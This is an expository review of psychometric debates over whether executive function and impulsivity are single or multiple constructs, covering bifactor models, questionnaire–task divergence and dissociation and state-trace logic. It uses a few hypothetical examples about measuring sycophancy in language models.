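Tests of executive function usually correlated at .40 or less, and many researchers concluded that executive function should be split into separate abilities. Miyake and colleagues objected that the tests could hide a common ability because they were unreliable and also required language, vision and other skills. Researchers also hadn't established what the tests measured, and had described the card-sorting test alone as a measure of shifting, inhibition, flexibility, problem solving and categorization.

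The team therefore chose simpler tasks, three for each of three abilities:

- Shifting means switching between tasks. In one task, people alternate between adding 3 to numbers and subtracting 3 from them, and the score is how much the switching slows them down.
- Updating means replacing old items in memory with new ones. In one task, people see a series of letters and have to remember the most recent ones.
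- Inhibition means holding back an automatic response. The tasks were the Stroop task, the stop-signal task and the antisaccade task, in which people must look away from a sudden flash.

The participants were 137 college students. None of the 36 correlations between the nine tasks was above .34. Averaging them by group gives the following picture, with correlations between tasks of the same ability on the diagonal:

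| | Shifting | Updating | Inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting | .29 | | |
| Updating | .16 | .25 | |
| Inhibition | .09 | .14 | .19 |

Tasks meant to measure the same ability correlated at .24 on average, and tasks meant to measure different abilities at .13. In a correlated-factors model, the factors correlated much more strongly than the tasks did: .56 for updating and shifting, .63 for updating and inhibition, and .42 for shifting and inhibition.

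These higher values come from the same reasoning as the correction for attenuation, with the correlations among tasks within each group in place of the reliabilities. For updating and inhibition, a rough calculation gives .14 / √(.25 × .19) = .64, almost exactly the published value. The result is sensitive to small changes in these correlations. If the average correlation among the inhibition tasks had been .12 instead of .19, the result would have been .81.

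The 95% confidence intervals for the factor correlations were wide: .29 to .84 for updating and shifting, .30 to .96 for updating and inhibition, and .09 to .76 for shifting and inhibition. None included 1, so Miyake and colleagues concluded that no two of the abilities were the same. They also concluded that the abilities had something in common, because a model with three uncorrelated factors fit badly.

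The evidence against a single factor was good. Chi-square, a measure of how far a model's predictions are from the data, was 15.88 points higher for one factor than for three, and chance alone would rarely produce such a difference. The evidence that updating and inhibition are different was much weaker. Merging them raised chi-square by only 4.00, just above the usual significance cutoff of 3.84. The researchers had also excluded two participants who strongly affected the correlations among the inhibition tasks, a small decision that could matter with a result this close to the cutoff.

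The two factors might also reflect the type of score, because all three shifting scores were based on response times and all three updating scores on accuracy. Miyake and colleagues argued that if the type of score were responsible, the model should have shown visible misfit, because the inhibition tasks used both types. They also gave the students more complex tests and found that different factors predicted different tests, which the type of score wouldn't easily explain. Shifting predicted how often people kept using an old rule in the card-sorting test, while updating predicted how many words they could remember while checking equations.

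Low reliability explains some of the weak correlations better than others. Two of the updating tasks had reliabilities of only .31 and .42, and correcting their correlation of .34 for attenuation raises it to .94. The inhibition tasks had reliabilities of .72 to .92, but their correlations are still only .22 to .27 after the same correction. These reliabilities come from single sessions, and the estimate for the stop-signal task in particular is probably too high. Still, noise within a session is not the main reason the inhibition tasks correlated so weakly.

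### The missing inhibition factor

Two of the researchers, Naomi Friedman and Akira Miyake, later moved to a bifactor model. In 2011, they and two colleagues reported results from a large sample of twins who had done nine similar tasks. All nine tasks loaded on a general factor, which they call Common EF. The updating tasks also shared a specific factor, as did the shifting tasks, but the inhibition tasks had nothing in common beyond the general factor. *Advancing understanding of executive function impairments and psychopathology* reports that an inhibition-specific factor was absent in two independent samples.

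*Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions* (Friedman and Miyake, 2016) describes a general pattern of "shared but distinct functions". In their theory, the general factor reflects the ability to keep a goal in mind and use it to guide behavior. Someone doing the Stroop task has to remember to name the color, and if they forget, they read the word instead. On this view, people may not need a separate ability to suppress the word, because a strong goal is enough. The specific factor for shifting may reflect how easily people drop one goal and take up the next.

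But the missing factor could also mean that inhibition tasks have very little in common. Under either interpretation, no separate inhibition factor would remain after researchers remove the general factor, so finding none doesn't show which interpretation is correct.

The study from 2000 is also in some tension with the idea that inhibition is identical to the general factor. If it were, updating and shifting would correlate only through inhibition, and their correlation would be the product of their correlations with it, .63 × .42 = .26. The estimated correlation was .56. In that sample, updating was closer to a general factor than inhibition was. The intervals are so wide that this may be due to chance, and the larger twin sample deserves more weight. Still, the study from 2000 is not evidence that inhibition is the core of executive control.

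*Bilingual advantages in executive functioning*, which reviews this work, reports that the tasks loaded on their three group factors at .40 to .71, so a factor explained as little as 16% of a task's variance. In the bifactor analysis of the twins, loadings on the general factor ranged from .39 to .50. Averaged over the nine tasks, the general factor explains about 19% of the variance and the specific factors about 15%. The remaining variance, roughly two thirds, is noise and variance unique to each task.

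The same loadings give the total score on all nine tasks an omega-hierarchical of about .61 and a total omega of about .76. Researchers could therefore use the total score as a moderately good measure of the general factor, but they couldn't use any single task that way.

### How often do these models fit?

Karr et al. reviewed factor analyses of executive functions from 46 samples with almost 10,000 people. Researchers studying preschoolers mostly favored one or two factors, while those studying adolescents and adults favored either three correlated factors or a bifactor model without inhibition.

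Karr et al. then tested how dependable these structures were. They took 21 sets of correlations from studies that included updating, shifting and inhibition, and simulated 5,000 new samples from each. They fitted seven competing factor models and counted how often the software both found a solution for each model and produced predictions close enough to the data by the usual standards.

No model passed consistently. In the adult data, the bifactor model without inhibition did best, but passed only 41–42% of the time on average, depending on the standard of fit. In the data from children and adolescents, the one-factor model did best, passing 32–36% of the time. The reviewers suspected that journals favor well-fitting models from samples that are too small, and that many of these models wouldn't replicate.

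Defenders of the unity-and-diversity model point to its replication record. *Executive Functions and Impulsivity as Transdiagnostic Correlates of Psychopathology in Childhood* calls the model well replicated, in samples as young as middle childhood. *The contribution of latent factors of executive functioning to mind wandering* refers to dozens of studies that tend to support three correlated factors, and to several that did not find an inhibition factor. This record is not a full defense, because publication bias would also produce published successes.

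A better reply is that even a correct factor model often fails in small samples. Chance variation in the correlations can prevent the software from finding a solution or make the model fit too poorly to be accepted. One study's choice of structure is therefore weak evidence, especially if the sample was small, and a pass rate of 42% doesn't mean that the model is wrong 58% of the time. *Advancing the understanding of individual differences in attentional control* (2020), a consensus paper, recommends sharing materials and data and working across laboratories, which would make larger samples possible.

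### Is inhibition a construct at all?

Doubts about inhibition predate the bifactor model. In 1997, Patrick Rabbitt reported that his laboratory had tried many Stroop-like tasks with the same logic but different materials, and had found no evidence that some people are consistently better than others at inhibiting responses.

The most direct test is a 2018 study by Alodie Rey-Mermet, Miriam Gade and Klaus Oberauer, who gave young and older adults eleven established inhibition tasks, including the Stroop, stop-signal and antisaccade tasks and two flanker tasks. The scores were reliable but correlated only weakly with one another. The researchers could fit a model with two factors, one for stopping a dominant response and one for ignoring distractions. Older adults did worse than young adults on the first and better on the second. This difference seems to support splitting inhibition in two,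 but the factors explained little of the variance in the tasks, and the researchers concluded that their findings cast doubt on inhibition itself as a construct.

The usual defense of a general inhibition factor is that inhibition tasks are too noisy to correlate. Simulations by Rouder and colleagues showed that noise is a serious problem for many studies, but this defense is less convincing when the tasks are reliable.

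Friedman and Miyake's model offers another defense. If two inhibition tasks share only the general factor and each loads on it at about .45, they should correlate at .45 × .45 = .20. The three inhibition tasks in the 2000 study correlated at .18 to .20, roughly as the model predicts. The model explains correlations near zero less well, and several published correlations between the Stroop and flanker tasks are that low.

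Neither side of the dispute has found a strong ability that all inhibition tasks share and other executive tasks don't. *Miyake Revisited*, which tested the original structure with an open-source set of tasks in 2026, also notes that several studies found no specific factor for inhibition. Researchers therefore shouldn't treat a Stroop score as a measure of "inhibition". It is less clear whether the Stroop task measures a general ability to maintain goals or mostly something specific to naming colors.

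### What else the tasks might share

If two thirds of the variance in a typical task lies outside the factors, even a small overlap in the tasks' materials can look like an ability. In the twin data, the two updating tasks that use letters or words loaded on the specific factor for updating at .52 and .57, while the third, which uses positions in space, loaded at only .19. The factor could therefore reflect memory for words and letters as much as updating.

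Miyake and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection and chose tasks that looked different on the surface. They thought shared materials almost certainly couldn't explain the whole pattern, though they admitted they couldn't completely rule it out. Adding several updating tasks without words or letters would be a good test. If these tasks loaded strongly on the same specific factor, its name would be easier to defend.

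*The Psychometric Structure of Executive Functions* describes a more radical view, that executive functions operate differently depending on the demands of each task. If so, a large share of task-specific variance is not a flaw in the measures, and a researcher who extracts a general factor discards most of what matters. But proponents of this view have to explain why the tasks correlate at all.

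The choice of tests also affects how many factors a study finds, so researchers have to decide which tests belong in a factor analysis before using it to count abilities. In *Advancing the Understanding of the Factor Structure of Executive Functioning*, Himi, Bühner and Hilbert (2021) gave 202 young adults executive tasks along with tests of working memory capacity, combining several pieces of information, and doing two things at once. A factor analysis of all the tests yielded five factors.

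*The common factor of executive functions* presents the strongest challenge to the general factor. In this study, 148 people completed a set of executive tasks. The researchers used a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a gradual accumulation of information and separates a person's speed in taking in information from their caution. They found one common factor instead of three, and differences in that speed accounted for all of the factor.

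They offer three possible conclusions. People may not differ in any ability specific to executive functions, the theory that groups these functions together may need revision, or the usual tasks may be unsuitable for measuring differences between people. They hesitate to accept the first because very poor inhibition, for example, is associated with serious problems in real life. The third seems more cautious, because a study can show that the tasks fail to capture executive control without showing that executive control doesn't exist.

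A defender of the general factor could also question whether speed and control are separable. Keeping the goal of a Stroop task firmly in mind may help someone take in the color faster, so adjusting for speed could also remove some of the control being measured. Adjusting a sycophancy score for capability has the same problem when capability influences sycophancy. This objection to separating speed from control is weaker if speed on simple tasks, with no conflict or switching, explains the common factor just as well. Researchers still disagree about this. *Genetic and Environmental Associations Between Processing Speed and Executive Functions* (2026) treats inhibition, updating and shifting as correlated but distinct abilities and studies how they relate to speed.

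### Why a good fit proves little

A bifactor model can fit well simply because it is flexible. Nine tasks give 36 correlations. To reproduce them, the one-factor model has nine adjustable loadings, the correlated-factors model has nine loadings and three factor correlations, and a full bifactor model has eighteen loadings. The one-factor model is also a special case of the bifactor model, with all specific loadings set to zero, so it can never fit better than the bifactor model.

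Common measures of fit penalize models for extra loadings, but the penalty may be too small. Wes Bonifay and Li Cai found in 2017 that bifactor models tend to fit even random data well. In real data, the extra loadings can also absorb small accidental correlations, such as one between two tasks that use the same pictures. A team that gave nine sycophancy tests to twenty language models would have to estimate almost as many loadings as it had models.

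The specific factors are particularly unstable. A specific factor depends on how much more strongly the tasks in a group correlate with one another than with the other tasks. In the study from 2000, this difference was about .17 for shifting, .10 for updating and .07 for inhibition. With 137 people, chance typically moves a single correlation by almost .09. These differences are based on averages of several correlations, which vary less, but the data still give little reason to keep a specific factor for updating and drop the one for inhibition. Each group also has only three tasks, so if one loads weakly, the specific factor depends on the single correlation between the other two.

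Even if the loadings are accurate, the general factor may not cause the correlations between tests. Godfrey Thomson made this objection to Spearman's theory of general intelligence in 1916, and Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway developed a modern version in 2016. They think tests of mental ability correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of processes, with no single process common to all the tests.

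Suppose, for example, that each of nine tasks draws on 25 independent, equally important processes. Shifting and updating tasks share four of these processes, shifting and inhibition tasks share another four, and updating and inhibition tasks share four more. The tasks within each group also share two processes that no other group uses. Each task's remaining 15 processes are unique to it.

The correlation between two tasks is the number of processes they share divided by 25. Two tasks from different groups share four processes, so they correlate at 4 / 25 = .16, while two from the same group share ten and correlate at .40. These are almost exactly the correlations from the bifactor example. A researcher who fitted a bifactor model would find general loadings of .4, specific loadings of about .5 and an omega-hierarchical of about .52, even though no process influences all nine tasks.

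The total score would still be useful for prediction, because it would summarize many processes that might matter elsewhere, but it would be a poor guide to intervention. If a real general factor caused the scores, a treatment that improved that factor should improve all nine tasks. In the example with overlapping processes, improving any one process would help at most six tasks, and a treatment that helped the shifting and updating tasks could leave inhibition unchanged.

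## The dispute over whether impulsivity is one trait

Studies of executive functions mostly compare tasks with one another. Research on impulsivity, roughly the tendency to act on the spur of the moment with little regard for the consequences, also uses questionnaires about how people usually act. The questionnaires correlate fairly well with one another, but the tasks correlate poorly both with one another and with the questionnaires. Psychologists disagree about whether impulsivity is one trait, several traits, or a term they should abandon.

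### The UPPS model

In 2001, Stephen Whiteside and Donald Lynam tried to bring order to the many questionnaires in use. As Duckworth and Kern (2011), in *A meta-analysis of the convergent validity of self-control measures*, describe it, they gave several published questionnaires to a large sample of undergraduates and ran a factor analysis on the individual questions. This let the questions form new groups across the original scales. They found four factors, and their initials give the UPPS model its name:

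- Urgency is difficulty in overriding strong impulses ("I have trouble controlling my impulses").
- Lack of premeditation is acting before thinking. People low on this trait agree that their thinking is usually careful and purposeful.
- Lack of perseverance is difficulty in sticking with boring or hard tasks ("I tend to give up easily").
- Sensation seeking is an attraction to exciting and risky activities ("I'll try anything once").

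Researchers later added a fifth trait by distinguishing negative urgency (rash action when upset) from positive urgency (rash action when elated).

Whiteside and Lynam thought that urgency, lack of premeditation, lack of perseverance, and sensation seeking were separate psychological processes that all lead to impulsive-looking behavior. They connected urgency with neuroticism, lack of premeditation and lack of perseverance with low conscientiousness, and sensation seeking with extraversion. Suppose one person spends all their savings on clothes after a quarrel, and another spends all theirs on a skydiving course they had planned for months. Both might be called impulsive, but advising the skydiver to think ahead wouldn't help, because they already had.

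The claim about separate processes goes further than the data, which only describe differences between people. Duckworth and Kern also count at least a dozen proposed structures other than the four groups.

They also checked the UPPS model against other researchers' data. With Lynam's advice, they assigned 80 popular questionnaires and subscales to the four traits. Different measures of sensation seeking correlated at .48 with one another and at .36 to .40 with measures of the other traits. The difference was consistent but small, partly because some questionnaires counted toward more than one trait. The other three traits weren't consistently distinguishable from one another. These results are decent support for treating sensation seeking as a separate trait, but only weakly support splitting impulsivity into four.

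### Questionnaires agree and tasks don't

The check on the UPPS model was a small part of Duckworth and Kern's meta-analysis. They collected 282 samples with 33,564 participants who had completed at least two measures of self-control, which they treat as the opposite of impulsivity. Some were executive tasks, such as the Stroop and go/no-go. Others were delay tasks, in which people choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. The rest were questionnaires filled in by the participants or by people who knew them, such as parents or teachers.

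| | Executive tasks | Delay tasks | Self-reports | Reports by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive tasks | .15 | | | |
| Delay tasks | .11 | .21 | | |
| Self-reports | .10 | .15 | .50 | |
| Reports by others | .14 | .21 | .48 | .54 |

The average correlation over all measures was .27, and Duckworth and Kern concluded that self-control is coherent but has several dimensions. But this average is hard to interpret because it combines correlations of about .50 between questionnaires with correlations of .10 to .21 that involve tasks. The type of measure explained 53% of the variation in the correlations, far more than any characteristic of the samples. The correlation of .21 between delay tasks comes from only four samples with 270 people in total.

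Duckworth and Kern didn't correct for unreliability because most of the studies didn't report enough information. We can make a rough correction using average retest reliabilities from a later study of impulsivity, .66 for questionnaires and .44 for tasks. The correlation between self-reports rises from .50 to .76, and between executive tasks from .15 to .34, but between self-reports and executive tasks it rises only from .10 to .19. These values are approximate because the meta-analysis covers different tasks and many children. Still, the tasks would have to be far less reliable for the corrected correlation between self-reports and executive tasks to be strong.

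In *Toward a theory of distinct types of "impulsive" behaviors*, Sharma, Markon and Clark (2014) combined published correlations and ran separate factor analyses on questionnaires and tasks. The questionnaires formed three factors, which matched the broad personality traits of neuroticism, disinhibition (low conscientiousness) and extraversion. The tasks formed four: inattention, inhibition, impulsive decision-making and shifting. The questionnaire factors were weakly to very weakly related to the task factors. In *The latent structure of impulsivity*, MacKillop and colleagues found a similar division into impulsive choices, impulsive actions and impulsive personality traits, which had little relation to one another.

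Sharma and colleagues also found that questionnaires and tasks each predicted problems such as substance use, gambling and delinquency, and that using both predicted them better than using either alone. If the tasks were mostly noise, adding them to the questionnaires would not have improved the prediction. The two kinds of measure barely correlate, yet each helps to predict the same problems, so they probably reflect different real influences on those problems.

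### Strickland and Johnson's case for rejection

Whiteside and Lynam split impulsivity into facets, but Strickland and Johnson (2020), in *Rejecting impulsivity as a psychological construct*, think this doesn't go far enough, because the facets don't belong to anything larger. They want psychologists and neuroscientists to stop using the word and name the specific traits and behaviors instead. The four parts of their argument don't all support the same conclusion.

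The psychometric premise is that impulsive traits and behaviors, such as poor response inhibition and a strong preference for immediate rewards, are largely uncorrelated and don't load on a single higher factor. The meta-analyses support this among tasks and between tasks and questionnaires, but not among questionnaires, where the correlation of .50 is fairly strong.

The neuroscientific premise is that researchers have found separate brain regions and chemical systems for different types of impulsive behavior, but no central mechanism. If so, impulsivity isn't a single mechanism, but an earlier influence, such as a gene or a stressful childhood, can still make all the separate mechanisms work worse in some people. Research on animals and people also describes partial overlap between the brain systems behind impatient choices and those behind hasty actions.

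The clinical premise is that different types of impulsivity affect health differently, and that measures of each type respond differently to drugs and therapy. Such differences are better evidence for a split than any weak correlation, because a therapist who knows only a patient's total score might choose the wrong treatment. But they don't rule out a general factor, because a treatment can change one specific part of impulsivity and leave the rest alone. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Psychologists* (2020), a press release about the paper, adds that psychiatry's diagnostic manual defines impulsive behavior differently for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and antisocial personality disorder. That is a good example of the jingle fallacy, but it concerns the manual's wording rather than patients.

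According to the release, many people came to see impulsivity as one trait because disorders such as addiction are linked to several of these characteristics at once. Johnson compares this to basketball. A player can be bad because they are short, can't dribble, miss free throws or never pass the ball, but that doesn't mean height and selfishness are the same thing.

The comparison is a persuasive argument against a common cause, but it doesn't show that the word "impulsivity" is useless. Basketball ability is a composite, and a coach can usefully rank players by it while knowing that they need different training. Psychiatrists could likewise use "impulsivity" to summarize several risks, as long as they didn't treat it as a cause, as people do when they say that someone gambles because of impulsivity.

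The cultural premise concerns how the word "impulsivity" affects research and public understanding. Strickland and Johnson argue that using one label for different mechanisms leads to misunderstanding, misguided hypotheses and artificial inconsistencies. For example, if a drug helps people stop a movement but doesn't make them more patient about money, one laboratory might report that it reduces impulsivity and another that it doesn't. A reviewer would then record a conflict where there is none. This is a reason to use precise names if the mechanisms really are different, but it isn't independent evidence that they are.

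Alternatively, some of the tasks may never have measured impulsivity. *Impulsivity and self-control as timeless concepts* (2025) criticizes the common practice of treating a preference for smaller, earlier rewards as a sign of impulsivity. For example, someone with rent due on Friday may choose a smaller sum today after careful thought. If the critique is right, a weak correlation between delay tasks and other measures is a reason to remove delay tasks from the set, but it is not evidence for or against splitting impulsivity.

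### A general factor in 48 measures

In *Impulsivity is a stable, measurable, and predictive psychological trait*, Huang, Luan and colleagues (2024) responded to the call for rejection. They thought earlier studies had looked for separate dimensions, or for a higher factor above them, and had neglected the possibility that one general factor influences the measures directly. They also wanted many more measures from the same people than any previous study had collected.

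The study's 1,676 participants, recruited online and aged 17 to 65, completed 10 questionnaires and 10 tasks within two weeks. Because most questionnaires have subscales and some tasks yield several scores, this gave 48 measures, 28 from questionnaires and 20 from tasks. Participants also answered questions about drinking, smoking, impulsive buying, impulsive eating, internet gaming, and their use of short videos and social media. Three months later, 196 of them repeated everything. The researchers registered their plan in advance and excluded people who failed too many checks for attention and honesty.

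The raw correlations were much like those in the meta-analyses. Questionnaires clustered together, except for those about sensation seeking and sensitivity to reward or punishment. Tasks correlated weakly with one another and with questionnaires. Task scores correlated strongly with each other only when they came from the same task.

Huang and colleagues then fitted a bifactor model with a general factor, which they call I, and six specific factors. The model explained 53% of the variance in the 48 measures. The general factor explained 20%, which is 38% of the explained variance. Huang and colleagues compare this with general factors in other fields, which explained 18% of the variance in risk preference, 35% in intelligence and 41% in psychopathology.

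| Specific factor | Source |
|---|---|
| Sensation seeking | Questionnaires |
| Sensitivity to punishment | Questionnaires |
| Sensitivity to reward | Questionnaires |
| Time estimation | One task, with four scores |
| Delay discounting (preference for earlier rewards) | One task, with three scores |
| Information sampling (how much people find out before deciding) | Two versions of one task, with four scores |

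The bifactor model fitted better than the alternatives, as flexible models usually do. It also fitted the retest data well, but those data came from people who were also in the first sample.

The evidence on stability is stronger. Scores on the general factor correlated at .85 over three months, a higher correlation than for any single measure or specific factor. The average correlation was .66 for questionnaire measures and .44 for task measures.

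Huang and colleagues tested whether the general factor helped identify the people who reported the most of each behavior, usually about the top tenth. Adding it to age, sex, education and occupation improved predictions for impulsive buying, impulsive eating, short videos and social media, but not by much for drinking, smoking or gaming. They suggest that the demographic information already predicted those three behaviors well, leaving little room for improvement. Adding the task scores helped only slightly, and only for social media.

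They measured accuracy with d′, which is zero for guessing and about 1 for predictions that are right 70% of the time. They called a predictor good if it raised d′ by at least 0.10. If both groups were equally large, going from 1.0 to 1.1 would raise accuracy from about 69% to 71%. A predictor could therefore pass the test but have little practical use, although the general factor may have raised d′ by more than 0.10.

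Finally, the researchers built a questionnaire for the general factor. They drew many random sets of 50 questions from the 263 in their questionnaires, and kept the questions that appeared most often in the sets that tracked the factor well. The total score on the new scale correlated at .93 with the general factor. In a new sample of 236 people, one factor again fitted the answers well. This result was likely from the start, because the researchers had chosen questions that agreed with that factor.

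### Impulsivity or self-described impulsivity?

The general factor explained much of the variance in the questionnaires but little or none in the tasks. Huang and colleagues report that it explained 20% of the variance across all 48 measures, and 34% when they analyzed only the 28 questionnaire measures. We would expect the 20% figure if the factor explained 34% of the variance in the questionnaire measures and none in the 20 task measures, since 34% × 28 / 48 is about 20%.

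Huang and colleagues call the rise from 20% to 34% a substantial improvement. But removing the tasks seems to have left the general factor about as strong in the questionnaires as before. The percentage rose mainly because the calculation no longer included measures that the factor had never explained. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that only a few tasks, such as information sampling and go/no-go, were even weakly related to the general factor.

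Participants also reported the predicted behaviors themselves, which creates a similar problem. One of the outcome measures is the Buying Impulsiveness Scale. Someone who says on one questionnaire that they act without thinking will probably say on another that they shop without thinking, even if they exaggerate both times. Drinking and smoking are easier to count, and the general factor added little to predictions of either. Predicting what people said three months later was a harder test, but it still relied on self-reports for both the trait and the behavior.

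The study therefore establishes a general factor in how people describe their own impulsivity. Defenders of the trait have a good argument that these descriptions are accurate. In Duckworth and Kern's data, self-reports correlated at .48 with reports by others, nearly as strongly as with other self-reports. A private habit of self-criticism wouldn't produce that agreement. The .48 could be somewhat too high, because parents and friends may partly repeat what a person says about themselves and both kinds of report use questionnaires. But parents and friends very likely also draw on behavior they have seen.

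Response bias probably inflates the general factor without creating it, because it accounted for only 9–16% of the variation between people in Meyer and colleagues' study.

Defenders of a single trait can also attribute the weak correlations to the tasks. Creswell and colleagues gave several questionnaires and four tasks to a large sample. According to Huang and colleagues, factors from the questionnaires generally predicted substance use and aggression well, while the tasks predicted almost nothing. If that result is typical, tasks are poor measures of whatever leads to impulsive behavior in daily life, and their failure to correlate is no reason to split the trait. But a meta-analysis by Sharma and colleagues found that tasks did add to prediction. Its correlations ranged from 0, between a gambling task and pathological gambling, to .66, between a questionnaire and delinquency. How well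 tasks predict behavior seems to depend on which task and which behavior a study includes.

Strickland and Johnson could reply that this defense gives them most of what they asked for. Scientists can't give rats questionnaires, so they use tasks to study impulsivity in rats, and much of the neuroscience of human impulsivity also depends on tasks. If the trait is what questionnaires measure, those studies are about something else, and researchers should stop calling it impulsivity.

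Those who would split impulsivity could question whether the general factor should be called impulsivity. Duckworth and Kern note that many researchers equate self-control with conscientiousness, and Huang and colleagues included scales for self-discipline and deliberation from a general personality inventory. The factor may be little more than low conscientiousness, in which case calling it impulsivity would be a jangle fallacy. To answer this, Huang and colleagues would have to show that their scale predicts behavior better than an ordinary conscientiousness scale.

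### Why questionnaires and tasks might diverge

Wennerhold and Friese (2020), in *Why Self-Report Measures of Self-Control and Inhibition Tasks Do Not Substantially Correlate*, argue that researchers should have expected a low correlation at most. They start from five studies by Saunders and colleagues, with more than 2,600 people in total, which found essentially no relation between a popular self-control questionnaire and the Stroop and flanker tasks. The low reliability of such tasks is one reason, but Wennerhold and Friese expect the correlation to stay low even with reliable tasks.

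One proposed explanation for the weak correlation between impulsivity questionnaires and tasks is that questionnaires measure typical performance and tasks measure maximum performance. People describe how they usually are on a questionnaire, whereas a task instructs them to be fast and avoid mistakes, so it measures how well they can do when they try. Almost anyone can eat an apple instead of a chocolate bar once, but the people who do well in life are those who usually do it. Research on job performance finds that typical and maximum performance correlate only moderately. In a study of how people manage their emotions, most participants knew which strategies were best, but not all reported using them.

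Self-reports also summarize behavior over months or years, while a task captures one session, and even very self-controlled people have careless days. If self-control on one occasion correlates at .30 with self-control on another, the average over 20 occasions would have a reliability of .90 by the Spearman-Brown formula. But even a questionnaire that captured people's long-run averages perfectly could correlate at no more than √.30, or .55, with their self-control on a single occasion.

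Finally, questionnaires ask about self-control in general, which covers many kinds of temptation, whereas each task requires people to resist one narrow and rather unusual impulse. Someone who can easily ignore the arrows in a flanker task may still find it hard to resist cake.

None of these explanations accounts for a near-zero correlation on its own, but together they could. In a hypothetical but plausible case, typical and maximum self-control correlate at .40, and inhibition in the laboratory correlates at .50 with inhibition of everyday impulses. If these two reductions are independent, the true scores correlate at .20. With reliabilities of .66 and .44, the observed correlation drops to about .11, almost the same as the .10 that Duckworth and Kern found between self-reports and executive tasks.

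If this account is right, people's average scores on inhibition tasks done many times in daily life, preferably with temptations that matter to them, should correlate more strongly with questionnaires than scores from a single laboratory session do. Wennerhold and Friese recommend this kind of repeated measurement. If the correlation stayed near .10, aggregation and unfamiliar impulses would be much less convincing explanations.

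The explanations also partly support splitting the construct. If a task measures what people can do and a questionnaire measures what they usually do, the two scores reflect different properties, even if both concern self-control. These properties matter for different decisions, since some depend on how well a pilot can react in an emergency and others on a student's daily habits. The difference between typical and maximum performance also can't explain why tasks correlate so poorly with one another, because people are asked to do their best on nearly all of them.

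### Which verdict fits which evidence

| Measures | Best-supported verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires about urgency, premeditation and perseverance | A general factor with specific parts | A conscientiousness scale that predicts everything the general factor does |
| Questionnaires about sensation seeking and sensitivity to reward or punishment | Undecided between specific parts and separate constructs | Clearly different causes or consequences |
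| Tasks compared with one another | Undecided, leaning toward separate constructs | Reliable, varied tasks for each proposed ability |
| Questionnaires compared with tasks | Separate constructs | A much higher correlation after repeated testing in daily life |
| Several kinds of impulsive behavior in one diagnosis | A composite | A common cause that treatment can change |

The conclusion about tasks is cautious because the specific factors that Huang and colleagues found could reflect either distinct abilities or the procedures used to measure them. Each of the three task factors came from several scores on a single task or on two versions of it. People who discount 50 yuan steeply also discount 5,000 yuan steeply, but that could reflect a trait or just a consistent way of answering such questions. To show that impatience is a separate trait, a study would need several delay tasks with different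 formats, and those tasks would have to correlate more strongly with one another than with tests of inhibition.

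## Looking for different causes and different consequences

To justify splitting a construct, researchers need positive evidence that its parts behave differently. Either some cause changes one part and not the other, or each part predicts an outcome that the other doesn't. A weak correlation between the parts doesn't establish much, because noise, test formats and a narrow range of cases can all produce one. Several well-designed delay tasks could show that impatience forms its own cluster, but that would only establish a pattern in the scores.

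### Single and double dissociations

A dissociation occurs when a cause changes one behavior but not another. In the standard example, damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, impairs memory for events but not the learning of skills and habits. This is a single dissociation. Damage to another structure, the striatum, does the opposite, and the two findings together make a double dissociation. *State trace analysis* (Ashby and Bamber, 2022) reports that such experiments led to the first proposals that people have several memory systems.

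A single dissociation is weaker evidence, because the two tasks may differ only in how demanding they are. Suppose both kinds of memory depended on one general capacity, and remembering events required 80% of it while learning a skill required 40%. An injury that left someone with 60% of that capacity would impair their memory for events but not their ability to learn skills. Similarly, if a language model's sycophancy comes from one general tendency to defer, a little training might stop it from abandoning correct answers, while stopping it from praising bad essays might take much more.

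A double dissociation rules out the explanation that skill learning and memory for events draw on a single capacity in different amounts. If skill learning needed 40% of that capacity and memory for events needed 80%, any injury that impaired skill learning would also impair memory for events.

But a single system can produce a double dissociation in other ways. Some people with brain damage read concrete words, such as "table", better than abstract words, such as "truth", and others show the reverse. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, reproduced this pattern by damaging a single artificial neural network that had learned to get from a word's spelling to its meaning. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words had more features of meaning, so they made better use of the network's recurrent connections, which feed activity back into it, and depended less on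 its feed-forward connections. Damage to the feed-forward connections therefore hurt abstract words more, and damage to the recurrent connections hurt concrete words more, although neither kind of word had its own module.

The network did have two separable parts, its two sets of connections, and the double dissociation correctly showed that they have different functions. But calling one the abstract-word system and the other the concrete-word system would be a mistake.

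Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, give a simpler reason for doubt. They found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism, and attribute them to the tails of a bell curve. Suppose researchers test 200 patients on two tasks, and the differences between each patient's two scores follow a bell curve. About five patients will be at least two standard deviations above the average difference, and about five will be at least that far below it. A researcher could then publish one patient from each end as a double dissociation. Comparing whole groups of patients chosen by where their damage is, rather than by their scores, largely avoids this problem.

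### State-trace analysis

Most dissociations are less clear-cut than these. Typically, an intervention has a large effect on one score and a small effect on another. In this invented example, a team has four versions of a language model that differ only in one hidden variable, their general deference:

| Deference | Gives up correct answers | Praises poor essays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 21% |
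| 3 | 48% | 40% |
| 4 | 50% | 65% |

Going from level 1 to level 2 raises the first score by 20 points and the second by only one. Going from level 3 to level 4 raises the first by two points and the second by 25. Both scores depend on the same variable but are most sensitive to it at different points on its scale. A team that saw only the scores might wrongly report that one change affects caving in and another affects flattery. Dunn and Kalish (2018), in *Functional Dissociation*, conclude that a dissociation is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence for more than one hidden variable.

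Newell and Dunn (2008) instead recommend state-trace analysis, which Donald Bamber introduced in 1979. Researchers plot the average score on one task against the average on the other, with one point for each condition. They assume that a higher value of the hidden variable never lowers either score, but not that equal steps in the variable produce equal steps in the scores. If a single variable is responsible, the points must all lie on one rising curve, as the four versions do. A fifth version that gave up 20% of its correct answers and praised 60% of poor essays would not fit, because it would give in less often than version 2 but flatter more than version 3. Kadlec and van Rooij describe this pattern, a reversed association, as sufficient to infer at least two processes.

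With real data, researchers also have to check whether a departure from the curve is larger than chance would produce. *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology* (Stephens, Matzke and Hayes, 2019) reports this check for two famous distinctions, including the one between fast, intuitive reasoning and slow, deliberate reasoning. In a well-known experiment, people judged whether arguments were logically valid. Under time pressure, validity affected their answers less and the believability of the conclusion affected them more, which seemed to show two kinds of reasoning. But the four types of argument fell very close to a single curve, so the answers may have depended only on how strong each argument seemed.

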